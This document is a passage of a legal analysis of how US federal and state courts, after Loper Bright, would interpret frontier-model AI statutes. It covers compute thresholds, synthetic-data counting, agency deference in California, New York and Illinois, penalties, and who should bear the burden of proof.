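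*Loper Bright* keeps this approach. It describes an agency's reading as especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has kept to it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Commerce would therefore benefit from publishing, soon after enactment, a careful explanation of how writing synthetic data resembles the reinforcement learning that the statute expressly counts. If a new administration reversed that position in 2029, the later reading would probably carry less weight. Across all standards of review in Barnett and Walker's data, agencies won 82.3 per cent of the time with long-standing readings and 59.8 per cent with readings that departed from earlier ones.

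Judges disagree about how much *Skidmore* requires of them. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reported that appeals courts had begun to diverge within a year. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), a report for an advocacy group that favours regulation, reports that some judges treat the agency's view as one aid among many, some consider it only on technical subjects, and a few think they must always consider it. In a handful of cases, judges used the *Skidmore* factors against the agency, for example because it had changed its position.

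The Americans for Prosperity Foundation argues that the Supreme Court now gives weight to an agency's view only as evidence of what a statute's words meant when Congress enacted them. If that is right, an explanation Commerce wrote in 2032 would be weak evidence of what "training" meant in a statute from 2027. A judge might still need the explanation to understand how developers train models.

### Facts, technical judgements and application

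The Administrative Procedure Act still requires courts to review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially. If Commerce had the power to decide coverage and found that a training run took 1.04 × 10^26 operations, a court would ask only whether the evidence reasonably supported that figure.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) shows how far this restraint can go. A federal board produced an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages, then approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court rejected the approval, partly because the report had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed. It explained that judges interpret the statute themselves, but when a statute leaves an agency to decide how much detail a study needs, they should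 ask only whether the agency's choice was reasonable and reasonably explained.

If Congress defined frontier models by capability and let Commerce choose the tests, *Seven County* would help Commerce defend its choice of benchmarks. A developer would have to show that the choice was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that other benchmarks were better. EU judges similarly defer to the European Commission's technical assessments. But the statute in *Seven County* only required the board to study environmental effects and did not dictate its decision, so a court might look harder at a finding that exposes a company to years of duties.

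Commerce might also lose the benefit of this restraint if it tried to impose penalties itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks a civil penalty for fraud, the accused has a right to a jury. *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026) describes the ruling as reaching other agencies' in-house enforcement too. Whether it would reach a frontier-model statute is uncertain, because that depends partly on how closely the government's claim resembles a traditional lawsuit. If the ruling did apply, a jury would decide the operation count and weigh Commerce's finding along with the other evidence.

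The weight of an agency's reading is hardest to determine when the agency is applying a statutory term to particular facts. The Supreme Court deferred to a labour board's conclusion that newsboys were "employees" in *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944), and to an agency's conclusion that a railway which burned coal and had arrangements with several mines was not a coal "producer" in *Gray v. Powell* (1941). *Loper Bright* treats these as decisions closely bound up with facts and adds that the Court was inconsistent even about those. For example, the Court once refused to defer to an official who had classed a warehouse as a public utility. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought it made no sense to separate such decisions from legal interpretation, because an agency that decides whether newsboys are employees is deciding what "employee" means.

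Suppose Commerce's rule counts synthetic data "used to train" a model, and the company threw away two thirds of what the older model wrote. Commerce would call counting the discarded part a judgement about how developers produce data, and ask the court to defer. The company would call it a question about the meaning of "used". Under *Chevron* this distinction mattered less, because Commerce could expect deference either way. The company now has much more to gain from calling the question legal. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation acknowledges that it is unclear what deference, if any, applies to questions that mix law and fact.

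### Recent disputes at the edge of a definition

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule on kits for assembling guns at home. The gun-control statute covers a "weapon" that can fire a projectile or can "readily" be converted to do so, as well as the weapon's frame. Sellers of the kits argued that a box of parts is not a weapon. The majority pointed to one kit that a beginner had turned into a working gun in about 20 minutes. It also reasoned that people often use the name of a finished thing for an unfinished one, as when a writer calls an unfinished draft a "novel".

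The same reasoning helps the government a little with a model still in training. If a developer has completed 9 × 10^25 operations of a planned 3 × 10^26, people in the industry might already call the result a frontier model. But the gun statute expressly mentions conversion, and neither the state definitions nor the imagined federal one has a similar phrase. The completed training is also still below the 10^26 threshold, whatever people in the industry call the model.

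*VanDerStok* may matter more for how the sellers brought their challenge. They challenged the rule before the government had applied it to them, and the Court rejected the challenge because the statute clearly covered at least some kits, leaving harder cases for later. If an association of AI companies challenged Commerce's whole rule on synthetic data, it might lose because the rule was plainly right about some developers, such as one whose older model generated data throughout the main training run. The company with the discarded solutions would then have to bring its own case.

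The Food and Drug Administration lost in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA* (2025). In 2024 it had issued a rule that treated medical tests as devices when a laboratory designs them and runs them on samples that doctors send in. A federal judge in Texas, relying on *Loper Bright*, held that a "device" in the statute is a physical article such as an instrument or a machine, while a laboratory's test is a professional service that may use devices. The agency withdrew the rule later in 2025, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

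An agency could make a similar mistake with AI if it confused a product with the models behind it. Suppose a company's assistant sends each question to one of three models, each of which took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. Commerce adds up the training operations and treats the assistant as a single frontier model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The company could cite the Texas ruling to argue that Congress regulated models and not the services built from them. Commerce would have a better case if the company had trained the three parts together and none of them worked alone, since they might then be one model.

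*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) concerns when a party can contest an agency's reading of a law. A medical practice had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unsolicited faxes. While the case was pending, the Federal Communications Commission decided that the law did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge thought he had to follow that decision, because another statute requires direct challenges to the commission's orders to be filed in an appeals court within 60 days. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a party may argue in a later enforcement case that the agency misread the law, unless Congress has clearly ruled it out. The judge must then decide the point independently, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

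A developer that missed the deadline for challenging Commerce's rule could therefore usually still contest the rule if sued. But plaintiffs can also contest an agency's reading, as the plaintiff did in *McLaughlin*. If Commerce had announced that synthetic data does not count, and the federal statute let employees sue, a safety engineer could still persuade a judge that it does. An agency's reassurance to a developer is thus not final unless the statute protects companies that rely on it.

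Old rules have also become easier to challenge. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for suing runs from the date a rule first harms the plaintiff. This allowed a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 to challenge a 2011 rule on the debit card fees that merchants pay. An appeals court has since used *Loper Bright* to strike down the fee rule, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026). A laboratory founded in 2036 could challenge a definition that Commerce adopted in 2028, unless the AI statute set its own deadline.

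### Justice Kagan's warning and its answer

Justice Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* warned that courts would now play "a commanding role" in regulation, and one of her examples was "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She argued that Congress cannot write complete statutes and usually wants the responsible agency to fill the gaps. For example, she asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a public-health statute. Many scientists at the Food and Drug Administration can answer that, but few judges would feel confident trying. She added that agencies know how a whole regulatory scheme works and answer to an elected president.

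The majority rejected the idea that a statute's silence shows what Congress wanted, because legislators may have failed to think of a question, or to agree on it, without meaning to delegate it to anyone. It added that judges routinely interpret technical statutes with help from the parties and the agency, and that Congress can amend a statute if it dislikes the result. Kagan replied that *Chevron* was a sensible guess about what legislators want, much like the presumption that a statute applies only inside the United States.

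The argument from expertise is stronger for some questions about AI than for others. Engineers at the Commerce Department would know better than a judge how to count operations when chips work at different levels of precision. But they would know no better than a judge whether Congress wanted to count an older model's work, although they could explain the consequences of either answer.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that Kagan probably overstated the consequences for AI, because Congress can expressly tell an agency to define a term. Executive Order 14110 included this kind of instruction, directing the Department of Commerce to set and update technical conditions. A statute with the same instruction would leave the agency much of the flexibility it had under *Chevron*.

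This is difficult because Congress has to know in advance which words will cause trouble. If Congress had authorised an agency in 2020 to update a threshold for training compute, it might not have thought to let the agency count the compute a model uses to answer questions. The paper warns that a narrow authorisation may prove too rigid when the technology changes. Congress could write a very broad one instead, but two constitutional doctrines make that riskier.

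Under the major questions doctrine, a court will not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorised it. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants. In the paper's hypothetical, a licensing statute lets an agency define frontier models by "technical conditions". The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover very capable models that developers have found a way to train cheaply. A sceptical court might hold that the general words "technical conditions" do not clearly authorise such a large expansion of licensing.

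Commerce's rule on synthetic data would be much safer. It affects only developers near the threshold and does not change the threshold. A company might answer that even a handful of AI developers matter enormously to the economy, but that argument would turn almost any rule about them into a major question. The doctrine is more likely to apply when an agency changes what kind of model the statute covers or what the developer must do before releasing it.

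The nondelegation doctrine limits how much power Congress can give an agency, even in a clearly written statute. The statute must contain an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. This test has been easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine in only two cases, both in 1935. In a dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter rule under which Congress would make the policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. A majority declined to tighten the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which upheld a system that lets the Federal Communications Commission set the payments telephone companies make towards service for rural and poor customers. The doctrine is therefore less of a threat to a frontier-model statute than it seemed in 2024.

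The amount of guidance Congress must give still depends on how much power it gives the agency. Congress can give little guidance if the agency is only deciding how developers should count repeated calculations, but must give much more if the agency is deciding which AI models need a federal licence. For the licence decision, a careful drafter would state the purpose of the category, list the factors the agency may consider, and expressly include capability among them. That would also help against a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

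### Counting wins and losses

Agencies' success in court has varied with the doctrine the court applied. Barnett and Walker found 1,558 agency readings of statutes in published appeals-court decisions that mentioned *Chevron*. Agencies won 71 per cent of the time overall. They won 77.4 per cent when the court applied *Chevron*, 56.0 per cent under *Skidmore*, and 38.5 per cent when the court gave the agency's view no weight.

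Most of the advantage came when a court found the statute ambiguous. Under *Chevron*, the agency won 93.8 per cent of the time when the court went on to ask whether the agency's reading was reasonable, but only 39.0 per cent when the court decided that Congress had answered the question. Judges partly chose which standard to use, however, and a judge who already agreed with the agency may have been more willing to call a statute ambiguous. The gaps therefore exaggerate how much the standards mattered, though the judges' choices probably don't explain all of the difference. Win rates also varied widely by agency, from 82.5 per cent for the Federal Communications Commission to 42.9 per cent for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

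The choice of standard seems to have mattered less at the Supreme Court. An earlier study by Eskridge and Baer, which Barnett and Walker used as their model, found that agencies before the Court won 76.2 per cent of the time under *Chevron*, 73.5 per cent under *Skidmore* and 66.0 per cent without deference.

The evidence since *Loper Bright* is thinner. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) covers the first six months after the ruling, using 111 appeals-court decisions that cited it and 121 trial-court decisions that discussed it seriously. Courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 per cent of the time but upheld other agency actions more than 60 per cent of the time. A new definition of a frontier model would be a new rule, so the first figure looks bad for Commerce. However, Craig thinks many of those rules would have been vulnerable even without *Loper Bright*, and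 several courts reviewed some of the same rules, so a few unpopular ones could skew the figure.

Goodwin and Holm examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months. They counted a win for the agency whenever the court agreed with its reading, even if the rule later failed for another reason. Agencies won 52 cases, or 57 per cent, but their success varied greatly with the way the court approached the statute:

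| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under *Chevron* had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading and considered *Skidmore* factors | 15 | 8 |
| The court chose the best reading without them | 34 | 19 |

The 16 wins in 18 cases seem to support the advice to delegate expressly, and *Skidmore* seems to have made almost no difference. Both conclusions are tentative because the groups are small. Judges may also be readier to find that Congress gave an agency discretion when they like its reading, or to call the statute clear when they don't. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation doubts that courts need to ask about ambiguity after *Loper Bright*. It also interprets the lower success rate as a sign that courts are correcting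 agencies that had exceeded their statutes.

Another small study, *How the Overturning of Chevron Affected Government Agencies*, points the other way. It compared 173 cases from before and after *Loper Bright* and found that agencies' success rate rose by 8.5 per cent. About a quarter of those cases came from the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose success rate also rose, so the result may reflect immigration more than technical regulation. Gluck et al., in *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, found that the decision was absent from most of the major healthcare cases.

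In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models to analyse about 500,000 published federal decisions going back to 1875, and checked the models against experts' work. He found no consistent link between a period's deference rules and how often agencies won, including when *Chevron* was decided in 1984.

Stiglitz explains why this does not prove that deference is irrelevant. When courts defer more, agencies may adopt bolder readings, so their success rate can stay the same even though courts are upholding bolder readings. Now that courts defer less, agencies could become more cautious. If Commerce's lawyers thought a judge would probably reject the rule on synthetic data, they might advise against issuing it. The company with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would then escape regulation without a lawsuit, so no count of court decisions would include its case.

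He also suspects that overworked judges tend to accept an agency's view in routine cases, whatever the official standard, and that in the few cases they care about, they tend to reach the result they want under any standard. The first federal dispute over whether a well-known AI model is covered would not be routine. Commerce should expect the judge to read the statute closely, and a 57 per cent average from cases about other subjects is a weak guide to her decision.

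## How state courts treat a state agency's reading

The statutes that now regulate frontier models in the United States are state laws. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass something similar, according to the Springfield Business Journal. *Loper Bright* interpreted a federal statute about how courts review federal agencies, so it does not bind a California court reading a California statute. State courts had been equally free to reject *Chevron*.

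A penalty suit under one of these acts would also normally stay in state court. A company can often move a lawsuit to federal court when its opponent is a citizen of another state, but a state does not count as a citizen for this purpose. Each state's highest court would therefore have final authority over what its own act means. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as sharing one core template, but the three courts could interpret the same words differently.

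### The rules in California, New York and Illinois

In California the leading case is *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha had bought musical instruments without paying tax and given some away as promotions. The state tax board said Yamaha owed tax on the gifts, relying on a published guide that summarised opinions by the board's lawyers. The California Supreme Court held that a lower court was wrong to treat the guide almost like a regulation.

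The court separated two kinds of agency rule. The first kind is made under lawmaking power that the legislature has delegated to the agency, and it binds the courts if it is within that power and reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. *Western States Petroleum etc. v. State Bd. of Equalization* (2013) quotes *Yamaha*'s description of such rules as "an authentic form of substantive lawmaking". The second kind gives the agency's view of what a statute means, which is only an opinion on a question for the courts.

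A state court still weighs the agency's reading of a statute, much as federal courts do under *Skidmore*. It gives the reading more weight when the subject is technical or closely tied to facts and policy. It also does so when senior officials considered the reading carefully, adopted it around the time the statute passed and have kept to it since.

Until recently, California courts made one large exception, for the Public Utilities Commission. Since 1968 they had accepted almost any reasonable reading by the commission of the statutes it administers. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Public Utilities Commission* (2025), environmental groups challenged a cut in what utilities pay customers for power from rooftop solar panels. The California Supreme Court held that the legislature had ended the special treatment in the 1990s for most of the commission's decisions, and sent the case back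 for a lower court to read the statute independently. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects “Uniquely Deferential” Standard* (2025) quotes the court as calling an agency's reading "one among several tools". Stoel Rives' *The California Supreme Court Addresses Standard of Review* notes that the ruling relied on *Yamaha* and that the old wording survives only for water companies. A developer in California can therefore expect *Yamaha* to apply whichever agency is involved.

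New York's leading case is *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980). State law let accident victims recover lost earnings, less 20 per cent, up to $1,000 a month. The insurance superintendent's regulation took the 20 per cent off the $1,000 limit, so nobody could receive more than $800. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, held that the deduction came off a person's actual earnings, so a high earner could receive the full $1,000.

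The court explained that judges defer to an agency and uphold any reading that isn't irrational when a question depends on knowing how an industry operates or on evaluating factual data. If the question is one of "pure statutory reading and analysis", the agency has no special competence and its view carries much less weight. The superintendent's office later became part of the Department of Financial Services, which now administers New York's AI act.

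Illinois courts are the most favourable to agencies. In *Church v. State* (1995), the state's supreme court held that courts should give substantial weight to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute that it administers, and should not replace a reasonable reading with their own. This rule is close to *Chevron*, but *Loper Bright* does not require Illinois to abandon it, though a developer could ask the court to reconsider.

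In *Hartney Fuel Oil v. Hamer* (2013), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a Department of Revenue regulation that conflicted with the tax statutes. The regulation treated the place where a seller accepted orders as the place of sale. A fuel company near Chicago accepted its orders through an office in a distant county with lower local taxes. The court held that the statutes required the Department to consider where the company actually carried on its selling.

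### Which officials have which powers

The three acts give officials quite different powers. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the text that the Illinois Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly:

| State | Who may make binding rules | Who only recommends changes | Who seeks or imposes penalties |
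|---|---|---|---|
| California | The Office of Emergency Services, only to designate equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents | Department of Technology | The attorney general, in court |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services, to implement the act "as needed" | The same office | The attorney general, in court; the office, after a hearing, for failures to file |
| Illinois | Nobody has a general power | The state's emergency management agency | The attorney general, in court; the agency, after a hearing, for failures to file |

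In California, no official can make a rule about training compute that would bind a court under *Yamaha*. New York's office can try to make a rule on the subject, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls its rulemaking authority broad. The Illinois agency decides what information a disclosure statement must contain, and it might argue that this includes an implied power to decide who must file one. Its reading could matter even without a regulation, because Illinois courts give weight to the views of the agency that administers a statute.

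### Whether an attorney general's argument gets any weight

If California's attorney general sued a developer and argued, for the first time, that the computing used to write synthetic data counts as training, a court would very probably give the argument no special weight. In *Culligan Water Conditioning v. State Board of Equalization* (1976), the California Supreme Court declined to defer to what it saw as merely the tax board's litigating position. An argument that lawyers develop to win a case has none of the features that courts look for under *Yamaha*, such as consistency over time. The developer could also argue that the legislature deliberately left the attorney general without power to adjust the definition.

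The attorney general might publish enforcement guidelines before suing anyone. This would help developers plan, but California requires agencies to follow a formal procedure before adopting rules of general application. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the state's labour standards agency had put a policy on seamen's overtime in a manual without following that procedure. The state supreme court held the policy void and interpreted the underlying rules for itself.

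State officials and legislators can ask the attorney general for a formal opinion on a legal question. Courts usually give these opinions considerable weight, though they are not bound by them. Ezel's *CA Opinion No. 23-701* (2025) summarises one from July 2025, which concluded that the body that hears tax appeals must give a tax regulation the deference described in *Yamaha*, but must apply the statute if the regulation cannot be reconciled with it. If a legislator asked in 2027 whether synthetic data counts, the opinion would be better evidence than a brief filed in 2029. A court might still discount it, because the office that wrote it would also be the plaintiff.

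New York's attorney general has even less claim to deference, since another office administers the act. If the Department of Financial Services had told developers that synthetic data does not count, and the attorney general argued in a brief that it does, a court would be unlikely to side with the attorney general on such a technical point.

The Illinois attorney general has a better claim. Under the enacted text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the emergency management agency must consult the attorney general about the incident reporting system and recommended changes to the act, and both offices review the reports. The attorney general could therefore say he helps administer the statute. But that work concerns incidents, not counting operations, and a reading that first appeared in a complaint would still look like an advocate's argument.

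### Fine-tuning another company's model, with no regulation

In the earlier example, company B added 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to a model that company A had trained with 9 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Suppose B releases the model without publishing anything and the state sues for a penalty.

A California judge would interpret the act independently. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* both treat the threshold as cumulative. That reading supports the state's claim that the model is a frontier model, but it does not address B's best argument, that a frontier developer must itself have "used" enough computing power.

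The Department of Technology's report could weaken the state's position. If it recommended amending the definition to cover companies that build on other people's models, B would cite that as a sign that the present definition leaves them out. The state could reply that legislatures often amend a law only to clarify it. Neither argument would decide the case, and B would probably win on the wording.

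New York defines a developer in the same words, and whose computing counts is a question of pure statutory reading. Under *Kurcsics*, the court would give little weight to the office's opinion. The court might give more weight to the office's view on whether to count calculations that chips repeat to save memory, because the answer depends partly on how engineers run their machines.

B could still lose in New York on the facts. The act treats a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person. Suppose B never filed a disclosure statement, and the office found after a hearing that A and B had agreed to split the training. A court would ask only whether the evidence reasonably supported that finding. An email in which A's managers discussed staying below the threshold could matter more than any argument about the word "used".

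B's position is weakest in Illinois. Public Act 104-0538 kept the shorter definition of a frontier developer, which covers someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". B would say that the phrase describes B's own training, which used only 2 × 10^25 operations. The state would say that the specifications include the original training run, so the total counts. Both readings are reasonable. If the agency had adopted the state's reading in a decision on B's failure to file, *Church* suggests that a court should uphold it.

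An Illinois court would also hesitate to overturn the agency if B argued that the law was undisputed and the agency had only applied it wrongly. In *AFM Messenger Service v. Department of Employment Security* (2001), a delivery company argued that it owed no unemployment contributions for its drivers because they were independent contractors. The Illinois Supreme Court treated this as a mixed question of law and fact, held that judges should overturn the agency only if they are firmly convinced that it made a mistake, and left the drivers covered.

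### The same question with a regulation

Now suppose that an agency issues a regulation that counts the base model's computing, whoever performed it.

In California the regulation would be void today, because no official has the power to issue it. The legislature would first have to give that power to an agency, such as the Department of Technology. If the department could define only "frontier model", the act would still not cover B, because the separate definition of "frontier developer" would still depend on how much computing B had used. If the department could define both terms, B would very probably lose. To win, B would have to show that the regulation went beyond the department's power or was not reasonably necessary to the act's purpose.

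B could also challenge the procedure. In *Western States Petroleum*, the court approved the content of a rule on taxing oil refineries but invalidated it because the tax board had not properly assessed its economic effects. A department that brought hundreds of companies under the act by counting base models would need to estimate what compliance would cost them.

A regulation would help the state less in New York. In *Kurcsics*, the court rejected a formal regulation because it misread the statute. If the office's regulation only declared that "used" includes computing by other companies, B could argue that it misreads the statute too. The office would do better to regulate something practical, such as how a company should estimate the computing behind a model whose maker has published no figures. Courts would probably defer to the office on that, but it would not settle whether the figure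 counts against B.

New York also limits how far an agency may make policy under a broadly worded grant of authority. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), a state health council had restricted smoking in indoor public places after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on a law. The Court of Appeals struck down the restrictions, partly because the exemptions for bars and other businesses showed that the council was weighing economic interests against health, which is the legislature's job.

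This creates a dilemma for the Department of Financial Services. If its rule counted every base model, it could cover even the student in the earlier example who spent $50 on fine-tuning. If the rule exempted small modifications, B could argue that the exemption is the kind of compromise that *Boreali* forbids. The state would reply that the council in *Boreali* wrote its rules without guidance from the legislature, whereas the AI act already contains a threshold and a list of what to include. That is a good defense of a small exemption, but a weaker one of a detailed scheme of minimum sizes and costs.

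In Illinois, the legislature would probably have to give the agency power to make rules first, since guidance on an agency's website is not a regulation. A properly made Illinois regulation has the force of law unless it conflicts with the statute. *Hartney* would not help B much, because the Illinois definition can reasonably be read either way. Of the three states, courts would therefore be most likely to uphold such a regulation in Illinois, even though its agency now appears to have the least power to issue one.

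### What penalties change

B could accept that the act covers it and still object to a penalty for not complying earlier. The constitutional guarantee of due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it demands. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its rules on disposing of toxic chemicals but cancelled a $25,000 fine because the company could not have known that reading in advance. A state court could likewise require B to publish a safety framework from now on without penalising it for not having published one before.

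The defence has limits. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's ordinance on items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs against a shop's challenge. The Court allowed laws that regulate business or impose civil penalties to be less precise, partly because companies can study a law beforehand and ask officials what it means. B has lawyers, knew that its model's total might exceed 10^26, and could have asked. Its defence would be much stronger if it had asked and received no answer, or had been told that it was not covered.

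In *Hartney*, the fuel company did not have to pay back taxes or penalties because a state law protected taxpayers who relied on the department's mistaken written advice. The AI acts contain no similar protection, so a developer that relied on an official's advice would have to argue from general fairness. Once a clear regulation took effect, B could no longer claim a lack of fair notice for anything it did afterward. The state therefore benefits from issuing a rule even where, as in New York, a court might give the rule little weight.

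B might also invoke the principle that courts construe penal statutes strictly, resolving doubts in favour of the person facing punishment. This is unlikely to work in California. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), the attorney general used a law against putting toxic chemicals into a "source of drinking water" to sue makers of brass faucets that leached lead. The companies asked for a strict reading because the law imposed civil penalties. The California Supreme Court replied that strict construction generally applies to criminal statutes, and that courts broadly interpret civil laws that protect the public. SB 53 also requires liberal construction.

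California's courts are warier of penalties that grow every day. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), a landlord who had cut off a tenant's utilities faced a penalty of $100 a day, which came to $17,300. The state supreme court found the penalty excessive and noted that it had always read such provisions narrowly. SB 53 has no daily penalty. The New York and Illinois laws do, and a company that wrongly failed to file for a year would owe $365,000, but courts in those states need not follow *Hale*.

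New York's act has no liberal-construction clause, which leaves more room for a strict reading. Its daily penalty applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, but the act never defines that term. It defines only the related terms "frontier model" and "large frontier developer." The text that the Illinois Senate passed has the same gap. B could argue that no one can owe a penalty over a category the legislature never defined. A court would probably take the phrase to mean a large frontier developer's frontier model, since only those developers have to file. But if it was already doubtful that the act covered the company, this gap would give a sympathetic judge another reason not to impose the penalty.

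## Arguments over who should bear the burden

A new statute could leave the burden of proof on the government, as California, New York and Illinois do, or put it on the developer, as the EU does when a provider wants an exception. The choice matters most when records are missing, as in the imagined California trial, where the company had deleted the last 12 days of logs from a run.

### Why developers might bear it

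The developer has the logs and can count its computing operations more easily than anyone else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that companies already produce much of the information a transparency law would ask for, so sharing it is a fairly small burden. They could give commercially sensitive details only to the government, if officials keep them secure.

The burden of proof also affects developers' incentive to keep records. A developer near the threshold may gain from poor records if the state has to prove the count, but could lose the case over 12 days of missing logs if it has to prove the count itself.

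The best reply is that the state needs developers' records and can get them without shifting the burden of proof. A statute could require every developer that uses more than, say, 3 × 10^25 operations to keep its logs for five years, and let a court presume that any missing logs would have hurt the developer's defense. The attorney general would still have to prove the case. This wouldn't catch a company that nobody suspects, but neither would shifting the burden, since somebody has to sue first.

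A second argument for putting the burden on developers is that a wrongly covered company writes an unnecessary report, while a dangerous model that escapes the law might contribute to a disaster. But the state definitions don't measure danger. A model trained with 1.04 × 10^26 operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 9.6 × 10^25, which legislators chose not to cover. Supporters can answer that mistakes aren't always so small. If the records are bad enough, a model that seems to be just under the threshold might really have taken 3 × 10^26 operations.

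### Why the state might bear it

A government that wants to impose duties and penalties on a company should have to show that the law applies to that company. This argument is stronger when coverage has more serious consequences. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a panel convened by California's governor wants officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. If the legislature tied that power to the frontier-model definition, a mistake about coverage could take a lawful product off the market. Someone who favours placing the burden on developers could accept this argument and place the burden on them only for reporting duties.

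Under a definition based on compute, most small developers would not need an expert on chip utilisation, which they may be unable to afford. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. A start-up that spent $2 million in total could use its cloud bills to prove that it had used far less compute. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on an earlier version of the California report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, also expect most developers to know whether they are covered, because the differences in compute are so large.

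Proving a negative is a more serious problem. Complete logs can prove that a run took 9 × 10^25 operations, but the developer would also have to show that the logs are complete and that no contractor did further training elsewhere. Proving that a model lacks an ability is harder still. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, some techniques applied after training improve a model as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would, so a developer would have to rule out techniques that nobody has tried yet. The fairest rule would require only that the developer test the model thoroughly with the best methods known at the time.

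The remaining worry is that officials will overreach. An official who doesn't have to prove that the statute covers a company can send demands to dozens of them, and many will comply because contesting the demand would cost more. Even without such demands, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* predicts that an uncertain definition will lead some companies to comply with duties they don't have. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want new AI rules to cost little if the risks prove unlikely, and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. A broad presumption of coverage might fail both tests. A narrower presumption that applied only after the agency produced a credible estimate would do better.

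In a dispute about operation counts, splitting the burden between the state and the developer seems better than placing all of it on one side. The state would first produce a credible outside estimate, the developer would then have to produce its logs, and the state would still have to persuade the judge. This would get the records into court without making every company prove that its systems fall outside the statute.

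### Weighing the two mistakes

The argument about consequences can be stated mathematically. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a model meets the definition. Let *a* be the loss from wrongly covering a model, and *b* the loss from wrongly excluding one.

If the judge finds the model covered, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*)*a*. If she finds it not covered, the expected cost is *pb*. Covering the model is therefore the cheaper choice when:

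(1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*

*a* < *p*(*a* + *b*)

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *b* = *a* and the threshold is *a*/2*a*, or 50 per cent, which matches the usual civil standard of proof. If wrongly excluding a model is four times as bad as wrongly including one, the threshold is *a*/5*a*, or 20 per cent.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose the only evidence is an outside estimate with a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 3 of the truth. At the 50 per cent threshold, the judge would find the model covered only if the estimate were above 10^26. At the 20 per cent threshold, an estimate of about 5.7 × 10^25 would be enough.

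Moving the burden of persuasion to the developer would not alone produce the 20 per cent rule, because that burden matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced. A legislature that wanted the rule would have to let the state win by showing a 20 per cent probability that the developer is covered, or make the developer show an 80 per cent probability that it is not. The second version would be more familiar to lawyers, because it resembles the "clear and convincing evidence" standard.

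### Why nobody agrees on the costs

SB 53 addresses catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Suppose complying unnecessarily costs a company $1 million. If compliance would reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in 100, wrongly excluding a model costs $10 million in expected damage, and the law should cover the model when the probability that it belongs in scope exceeds 9 per cent. If compliance would reduce the chance by one in 10,000, the mistake costs $100,000 and the threshold rises to 91 per cent. Reasonable people could defend either figure. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about such risks, so the evidence needed to set the standard may arrive only after some years of applying the law.

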